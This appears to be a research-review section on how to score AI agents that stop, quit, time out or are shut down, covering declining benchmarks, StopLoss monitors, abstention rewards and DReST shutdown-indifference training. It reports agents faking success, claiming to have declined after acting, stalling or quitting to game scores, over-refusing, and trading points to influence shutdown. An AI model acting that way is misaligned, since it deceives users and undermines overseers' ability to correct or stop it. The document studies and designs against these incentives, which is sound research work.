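The agent gets credit for declining only if it explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have declined, it took no harmful action but never told the user about the problem, so it got no credit. In another 2.6%, it carried out the action and then claimed to have declined. Some agents cancelled a flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Explaining this honestly is still better than lying, but it is too late to count as a good stop.

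A judge can also grade the agent's conduct in more detail. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) scores an agent's reasoning and action from 0 to 2 when the goal is unachievable. In these cases, agents sometimes invented buttons that weren't on the screen, skipped the impossible step, or reported success too soon.

### Quitting in the middle of a run

A run can become hopeless even when the task can be done. For example, a model may take a wrong turn in a mathematics problem and write thousands more tokens before giving a wrong answer. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat quitting as an action that the model can take at any token for a fixed reward r. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Their rule is to quit when V, the value of the unfinished response, is less than r. Ignoring any KL penalty, V is the chance that the response will end in a right answer.

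If r is 0.3, the model continues while its chance of success is 60% or 45% and quits when it drops to 25%. The paper proves that, with exact values, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing or always quitting at the start.

The rule can still quit too early, because V leaves out the option of quitting later. Suppose V is 0.25 because the next few steps will either raise the chance of success to 50% or reduce it to 0, with equal probability. Quitting now earns 0.3. Continuing for those steps, then quitting only if the chance has fallen to 0, earns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The proof that the rule is optimal applies only if the model already answers as well as any model could and there is no KL penalty. Davidov and colleagues allow for recoveries when they compare their rule with quitting at a fixed position.

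In their experiments, a small network estimates V from the model's internal activations. The table shows results on OlympiadBench, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with the threshold set so that the model quits 90% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy without quitting | Accuracy of finished answers | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 91% | 75% |

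The finished answers are much more reliable, but the models finish few problems. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 gets about 6 right instead of 16, and Qwen2.5 about 9 instead of 43. Quitting this often beats never quitting only if each quit is worth at least 0.11 points for Phi-3 or 0.38 for Qwen2.5. A quit might be worth that much if a stronger model or a person takes over the problem.

### Stopping the agent from outside

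The quitting reward in that work sets a threshold and isn't used to train the language model. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes the decision to quit away from the agent entirely and gives it to a monitor, a group of small language models trained on finished coding runs. Every three steps, starting at step 5, the monitor reads the agent's last three actions and their results and estimates the chance of failure. If the estimate is too high, it ends the run. The researchers set the cutoff so that the monitor should stop no more than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

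| Benchmark and agent | Successful runs kept | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 72.2% | −24.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | −30.6% |

In the second row, the monitor stopped no runs. In the third, it stopped about 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded, far above the 5% target. Total spending fell by about 45% and solved tasks by only 28%, so the cost per solved task still fell, but this would not be a saving for a user who needs those 40 solutions.

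Larger models cost too much to use as monitors here. On SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling failing runs from successful ones. But its checks cost $127, compared with $0.44 for the small monitor, and using it raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

StopLoss saves money but does not change what the agent gains by faking success. It may even favour runs that cheat, because Liang and colleagues trained it on the verifier's results. If a cheating run passed the tests, its steps went into the training data as signs of success.

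### Paying for stops without breeding quitters

If an honest stop earns points, an agent might stop on tasks it could have done. Che and colleagues saw this problem in question answering, where models stopped answering altogether (see "Training a model to abstain"). For agents, the risk depends largely on whether the scorer checks the reason for stopping.

The table compares an agent's expected scores on a task that is probably feasible and one that probably isn't. The agent would complete a feasible task 40% of the time and could get a faked result past the scorer 30% of the time, with no penalty if the fake is caught. The table assumes that the agent correctly names the obstacle whenever there is one.

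| Choice | 10% likely to be impossible | 95% likely to be impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Fake | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Stop, 0.5 points for any stop | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stop, 0.5 points only for a correct reason | 0.05 | 0.475 |

If any stop earns 0.5 points, the agent can expect to score best by giving up on both tasks. If a stop earns those points only when the agent gives a correct reason, it should score best by attempting the first task and stopping on the second, which cannot be done. If stopping earns nothing, it should score best by faking the second task.

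In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave agents blocked versions of tasks from Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench. An agent got credit only if it identified the obstacle, fabricated nothing, and formally abandoned the task for the right reason. Before any changes, GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked Terminal-Bench tasks but met all the conditions in only 26, which suggests that recognising an impossible task is easier than responding to it correctly.

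They then searched automatically for better harnesses, leaving the model unchanged. One search optimised for correct stops on blocked tasks, and another also counted completed feasible tasks. On new retail tasks from τ²-bench, the model completed 9 of 32 feasible tasks with the first search's harness, down from 19, and stopped correctly on no more blocked tasks than before. With the second search's harness, it still completed 19.

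So checking the reason wasn't enough when the search never saw a feasible task. No selected harness in the paper falsely abandoned more than about 6% of the feasible tasks, so the agent must have failed most of the lost ones in some other way. A benchmark that counted only false declarations of failure would have missed most of those losses. Chen and colleagues ran each retail task only once, but a fall from 19 to 9 is hard to explain by chance alone.

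They also had to check whether the agent itself had declared that it was stopping. In one test, the harness submitted a declaration abandoning the task whenever it detected an obstacle. A simple scorer would have given credit for 53 of 64 tasks, although the agent had written none of those 53 declarations.

Two training methods base the reward for stopping on the model's ability instead of a stated reason. In *TIAR* (2026), the reward for abstaining on a question falls from +1 to −1 as the model's success rate on it rises from 0 to 100%. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar reward for search agents and lowers it further when they refuse too often. Both rewards discourage quitting on easy questions. But under *TIAR*'s reward, a model that never succeeds can earn as much by abstaining as a perfect model earns by answering, so in principle it could gain by staying incompetent. A reward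 for naming a real obstacle avoids this problem because an agent's lack of ability doesn't make a task impossible.

Checking a stated reason is easy in these tests because the researchers created the obstacle. In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance whether an obstacle exists. *CURA* addresses this by having a planning model record why a task looks infeasible while a second agent attempts it. The system accepts the reason only if the attempt can't succeed. This guards against giving up without trying, but it uses some of the computing time an early stop would have saved, and a failed attempt may only mean that the second agent wasn't good enough.

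## What a neutral score would be

The examples so far used a convenient score for an honest stop, such as 0.5, without explaining how to choose it. A neutral score would not encourage or discourage any ending without good reason. It could be the value of what happens after the agent hands the task back, the value the run could still have earned, the result of doing nothing, or the score of a guesser or an average competitor. Another option is to make no training update from the run.

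A designer can use such a reference point in two ways. They can shift every score so that the reference gets 0, which makes results easier to read but doesn't change what an agent should do if each run gets a single score. They can also give an unfinished run the score the reference would have earned, which changes when an agent should stop rather than try.

### Handing the task back

Suppose success is worth 1 and an error that nobody notices is worth −2. If the agent hands the task back, a person completes it, but the time they spend reduces the value by 0.6, so handing back is worth 0.4. An agent with probability p of success scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average by trying, which is better than handing back only if p is above 80%.

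If the designer scores the handback 0 instead, the agent should try whenever p is above 67%. At 70%, it would try and produce 0.1 on average, although a handback would have given the user 0.4.

The right value for a handback depends on who takes over. If nobody is available until the next day and the handback is worth only 0.1, the agent should try the task only when its chance of success is above 70%. If a stronger model can do the job cheaply and the handback is worth 0.8, that threshold rises to 93%. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022) make a similar point in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* about programs that take too long, which users eventually stop in favor of a backup plan. A delivery company sends its drivers out with the best routes it has, while a chip maker may have to choose between shipping an unverified design and scrapping it.

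An agent that hands back every task would score 0.4 on average here, even though the user could have got the same help without it. A benchmark that uses this value should therefore publish 0.4 as the score of an agent that never attempts a task.

### Being cut off halfway

If an outside limit cuts off the same agent halfway through a task, when it still has an even chance of success, the value of continuing depends on what the agent would have done next.

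| After the cut-off point, the agent would have | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Finished and submitted without checking | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 |
| Handed the task back at once | 0.4 |
| Finished, checked, and handed back any failure | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 |

If the agent can check its result reliably, the continuation value is 0.7. Scoring a cut-off run at 0.4 would discourage work worth continuing. But a score of 0.7 would be too high for a voluntary handback, because it would raise the threshold for trying to 90%. An agent that was 85% sure would hand back a task it should attempt.

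If the limit is a real deadline, continuing the run later has no value. The user gets half-finished work, possibly with no explanation, and that may be worth less than 0.4.

Methods that keep value estimates can fill in the continuation value by bootstrapping. With GRPO, a developer could instead restart the run several times from a saved copy and average the results. In this example, the average of eight restarts would typically be off by about 0.1. Restarting takes extra computing time and works only if the developer can restore the agent's whole environment.

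### Doing nothing as the zero point

Researchers who study side effects try to stop agents from changing the world more than their task requires. Their methods compare the state an agent produces with a baseline, often the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes an inaction baseline, in which the agent did nothing from the start, and a stepwise inaction baseline, in which it did nothing only from the previous step.

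The inaction baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own work. For example, an agent that has been rewarded for fixing a leaking pipe could reduce its side-effect penalty by making the pipe leak again. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive, because the pipe stays fixed if the agent does nothing after the repair.

Doing nothing isn't always safe, however. If the baseline for a self-driving car is to take no action, the car isn't penalised for damage that would also have happened with nobody steering. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) suggests following the road as a better baseline, but notes that such a baseline is hard to define in general.

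An agent that quits a job halfway raises the same problem. If it stops after moving half of a company's records to a new database, neither database may work, whereas the old one would still work if the agent had never started. A score of 0 might suit an agent that never starts, but it would be too high for one that stops halfway.

Several benchmarks set 0 at the starting point or at a trivial solution. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluator METR, gives 0 to the solution the agent starts with. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) gives 0 to a trivial policy, such as a random guess or a default recipe, and 1 to the best known result. For a raw result x, the score is

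$$\text{score} = \frac{x - x_{\text{trivial}}}{x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{trivial}}}$$

If the trivial program takes 100 seconds and the best known one takes 20, a program that takes 60 seconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 120 scores −0.25. *FrontierCS* (2025), a set of open-ended programming problems, gives 0 to anything below its trivial baseline, so the 120-second program would score 0, the same as the trivial one. An agent that has found no improvement then loses no points by trying a reckless change. Such a change does no harm on a benchmark but could do a lot of harm on a user's live system.

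In the handback case, silently leaving the task undone is worth 0 if the delay does no harm. Handing it back is worth 0.4 more because the user then knows that someone still has to do the work.

### Chance and the average competitor

Forecasting contests use two other zero points. On the forecasting site Metaculus, people give probabilities for future events. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, its Baseline score gives 0 to a forecast that treats all outcomes as equally likely, and 100 to a perfect one. For a yes-or-no question, this works out as

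$$\text{Baseline score} = 100\,(1 + \log_2 p)$$

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't. If 80% is the true chance, the average is +28.

Metaculus also gives 0 for any time without a forecast. A forecaster whose probabilities are accurate has no reason to abstain, since even a forecast of 50% can't score below 0. But an overconfident forecaster can lose points. Someone who says 90% when the true chance is 60% scores about −42 on average.

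The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, so the average participant gets 0. Skipping a question in a tournament also scores 0. A forecaster who expects to do worse than average therefore has an incentive to skip, even if the forecast would be better than chance.

Leaving skipped questions out of the average would be worse. When Metaculus first tried ranking users by average Peer score, the winners had forecast fewer than five questions and been very lucky. With a minimum of 30 questions, the winners had forecast between 30 and 40.

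When a question ends early, Metaculus still averages a forecaster's score over the question's whole planned life, counting the remaining time as 0. Suppose a question is due to run for 100 days, and there is a 20% chance that the event happens on day 10 and ends the question. Otherwise it never happens. If Metaculus averaged only the days before the question ended, the first ten days would make up the whole score after a Yes but only a tenth of it after a No. The best forecast for those days would then be 71% instead of the true 20%. Counting the missing days as 0 makes 20% the best forecast. Similarly, leaving out the missing part of an AI system's run can distort its score when success or failure affects how much is missing.

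The average score of a random guess is a poor neutral score for handing back most tasks. On a four-option question where a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns −2, a blind guess earns 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25 on average. If handing the question back also earned −1.25, the agent would do better to answer whenever it was more than 25% sure. On an open-ended task, a random attempt nearly always fails, so under the same rule the agent would do better to try almost always.

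The average competitor's score has a different problem: it changes with competitors' performance. If competitors average 0.1 on a task and handing the task back earns the same, the agent should attempt it only when its chance of being right is above 70%. If they improve to 0.7, that threshold rises to 90%, even though an error harms the user no more than before.

The last candidate is to mask the run so that it causes no update. This also relies on an average, because it in effect gives the run its group's average score. That is reasonable if a server failed at random, but not if the agent reaches its limit mostly on tasks it can't do.

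### How solver contests score timeouts

Contests between problem-solving programs have dealt with timeouts for decades. In the SAT Competition, programs called solvers try to decide whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It ranks them by PAR-2, a penalised average runtime in which an unsolved problem counts as twice the time limit. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the main track's limit in 2025 was 5,000 seconds, so a timeout counted as 10,000. PAR-10, another common version, would count it as 50,000.

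SAT Competition (2025) explains that PAR-2 rewards speed as well as the number of problems solved. SMT-COMP, a contest for a related type of solver, decides its winners mainly by the number of problems solved.

The multiplier can change which solver wins. Suppose solver A solves eight of ten problems in 100 seconds each, and solver B solves nine in 2,000 seconds each. The table gives their average penalised runtimes in seconds.

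| Score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAR-1 (a timeout counts as 5,000) | 1,080 | 2,300 | A |
| PAR-2 | 2,080 | 2,800 | A |
| PAR-10 | 10,080 | 6,800 | B |

The winner changes when the multiplier passes about 3.4. Graham and colleagues call the multiplier arbitrary and point out that the penalised runtime can fall when the time limit rises. For example, if a solver needs 1 second for half of its problems and 5,100 seconds for the rest, its PAR-2 score is about 5,000 seconds with a limit of 5,000 seconds, but about 2,550 with a limit of 5,200.

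They also show that PAR-1 gives no value to solving a problem, only to using less time. Extending their calculation gives the value that any multiplier c implies. With a time limit of κ seconds, a solution is worth

$$v = (c-1)\,\kappa$$

seconds of computing time. With a 5,000-second limit, PAR-2 therefore values a solution at 5,000 seconds of computing, and PAR-10 at 45,000, or 12.5 hours. Doubling the limit doubles those values, even if users need the solutions no more than before.

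Graham and colleagues start from what the user wants. They state six conditions for reasonable preferences between solvers, including that faster is never worse and that solving a problem is better than failing to. From these they prove that the user should choose the solver with the highest average utility u(t, κ), where t is the time a run needs and κ is the time available. To find the utility of a solution after t seconds, the user imagines a gamble between getting the solution immediately and never getting it. The utility is the chance of an immediate solution at which the gamble is exactly as good as waiting t seconds. It falls from 1 for an instant solution to 0 for a timeout.

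With a firm deadline at 5,000 seconds and no benefit from finishing sooner, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.90. If the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 5,000 seconds, a solution at t seconds has an expected utility of 1 − t/5,000, and A scores about 0.78 and B scores 0.54. A timeout is worth 0 to both users, but the first prefers B and the second prefers A because they value late solutions differently.

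The choice of utility function also matters with real data. Graham and colleagues rescored the parallel track of the 2021 SAT Competition with several utility functions, and each gave a different top three. They also took 972 configurations of one solver and chose the best one for each of four utility functions. A configuration chosen for one function sometimes achieved only 63% of the best available utility under another.

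Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025) acknowledge in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* that users may not know their own utility function, and use runtime data to work out which utility functions would make a given solver the best choice. Contest organisers also have to choose how to rank solvers. According to slides from CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, the 2025 contest in pseudo-Boolean solving had about 200 possible rankings, before allowing for different scoring schemes. Participants at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, favoured making such choices explicit and easy to understand.

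The main version of the theory assumes that every finished run gives a correct solution of the same quality. This assumption suits the SAT Competition, where solvers must supply proof of their answers and the organisers disqualify any that give incorrect solutions. A language model can finish quickly with a wrong answer, so its designers must also put a value on errors.

### Making an agent indifferent to when its run ends

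Researchers who want to be able to shut down advanced agents have a different aim, which is to give an agent no reason to resist shutdown or to cause it. An agent has a reason to resist if it expects more reward from continuing than from shutdown, and a reason to cause shutdown if it expects less. A fixed score for shutdown can't remove both reasons in every situation, because the value of continuing varies. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) cites work by Martin and colleagues on agents that receive negative rewards and seek shutdown.

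Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a varying term to the agent's goals so that shutting down always has the same expected value as continuing. This resembles giving the agent the continuation value as reward at a cut-off, and it needs a good estimate of that value.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, aim instead for an agent that has preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. They define a lack of preference as choosing at random. They train the agent with a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories).

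The agent plays the same small game many times without being able to see or remember how long its earlier runs were. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

$$r = \lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

Here k is the number of possible run lengths, and a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length. m is the largest total coin value it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9.

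Suppose a run can be long or short, and the agent has chosen long in its first four runs. In the fifth, collecting everything earns 0.9² = 0.81 if the run is long and 0.9⁻² ≈ 1.23 if it is short. The agent would gain by alternating, but it can't remember its previous choices. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises the reward chooses each length with equal probability and then collects as much as that length allows.

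In the first DReST experiment, a run ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and took the best coin within reach in both short and long runs.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many such games and tested them on new ones. The DReST agents chose between lengths much more randomly than ordinary agents did, and collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers suspect that random choices reduced overfitting, in which an agent learns details of its training games that don't carry over to others.

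A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports tests on two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, Qwen gave the longer runs a probability of 99.5% and Llama 79%. After training, both gave them about 50%.

Another test measured whether the models would give up points to influence when they were shut down. For example, suppose short and long runs are equally likely and earn 2 and 10 points, an average of 6. By giving up 1 point, the model can make a long run 90% likely, which raises the average to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2. An agent that maximises its average score would make this trade, but one that doesn't care about run length shouldn't, because it would earn 1 point less in either kind of run. On questions with this structure, DReST training cut the average probability of making the trade from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

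These results show that the training carries over to a new kind of choice, but the models still often gave up score to influence shutdown. In a control test, Llama had also become reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this indifference leads a DReST agent to choose the shorter run about half the time, even when a longer one would do far more good. The loss has no upper limit, because dividing by m gives the best short run the same reward as the best long one. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. They argue, but haven't yet tested, that an indifferent agent could still be useful in the real world, where it can't simply choose a run length.

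Thorstad also questions whether developers need to accept this drawback. An agent that cares about human preferences could treat a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would do harm. DReST is meant for agents whose goals have gone wrong, so the disagreement is partly about how likely that is. Another concern is that an indifferent agent might create other agents that aren't indifferent. The researchers reply that exact copies would share its indifference, and that the agent wouldn't benefit from hiding what it was doing.

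DReST's aim is wrong for ordinary timeouts. If an agent could finish a job properly in two hours, its user doesn't want it to choose at random between doing that and producing a poor result in one hour.

### Comparing the candidates

The table applies the candidate scores to the handback case, where success is worth 1 and an unnoticed error −2. The last column shows how an agent could exploit each score.

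| An ending earns | Value here | Try above | Possible exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What follows a handback | 0.4 | 80% | Hand back easy tasks if the value is set too high |
| The continuation value | 0.7 | 90% | Stall if the estimate is too high |
| The result of doing nothing | 0 | 67% | Quit halfway and leave a mess |
| The score of chance (four options) | −1.25 | 25% | Guess |
| The average competitor's score | 0.1 | 70% | Skip tasks that others do better |
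| No update | The group's average | Varies | Avoid finishing tasks it would probably fail |

The continuation value is the right score for a cut-off that the agent didn't choose, but its 90% threshold is a reason not to give that score for a voluntary stop. An agent can also choose to be cut off by working slowly. Even if the continuation value is estimated perfectly, the agent loses nothing by stalling, while the user waits and the developer pays for the computing. A small time penalty would discourage stalling but bring back some of the pressure to quit early.

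A handback score of 0.4 still works when GRPO compares each response with its group's average. If a model's attempts at a task succeed 80% of the time, they also earn 0.4 on average, so training neither encourages nor discourages handing back. Training favours handing back on harder tasks and trying on easier ones, as it should. However, dividing by the standard deviation can still distort the effect, and a model can still learn to hand back everything. Giving a handback the average competitor's score works less well. If the other responses in the group serve as the competitors, a handback gets their average and an advantage of about 0 on every task, so the model never learns when to hand back.

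The candidates also put the burden on different people. When an agent hands a task back, someone else has to do the work, and the score of 0.4 already accounts for that person's time. A score based on doing nothing leaves out the harm of a delay unless the designer adds it. Masking a run wastes the developer's computing time, and if the mask hides a bad habit, users suffer from it later.

### One zero or several

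Scoring every run that ends without a result as 0 has practical advantages. Evaluators don't need to estimate what a person's time is worth or what a stopped run might have achieved. Different laboratories can apply the same rule, and an agent gains nothing by making one kind of failure look like another. Users are also often in much the same position whether an agent crashed, timed out or gave up.

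The rule can work well as long as errors score below 0. Suppose the agent's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, and it knows its chance on each. The table shows the average value to the user when the agent follows each scoring rule, if a handback is worth 0.4.

| Scores for error / handback | Agent tries above | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0% | −0.50 |
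| −2 / 0 | 67% | 0.43 |
| −2 / 0.4 | 80% | 0.46 |

Penalizing errors accounts for nearly all the improvement here, and scoring a handback at its exact value adds only 0.03. Scoring it exactly matters more when good help is easy to get. If handing back were worth 0.8, scoring it 0 would give the user 0.70 on average, compared with 0.81 for the correct score.

The case for separate values is stronger in training, where each score changes future behaviour. If a handback, a cut-off and a server crash all score 0, training discourages them equally, even though the agent should sometimes hand a task back, a promising run may have needed more time, and the agent couldn't have prevented the crash. A handback should score what it is worth to the user. A run cut off from outside should receive the score it would be expected to earn if it continued, if the developer can estimate that. A crash before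 the agent has done anything should produce no update.

Scoring each kind of ending differently works only if software outside the agent's control records why each run ended. When the record is unclear, a developer can assign the lowest score among the plausible causes. This sometimes penalises an agent for a slow server, but it keeps the agent from gaining by obscuring the cause.
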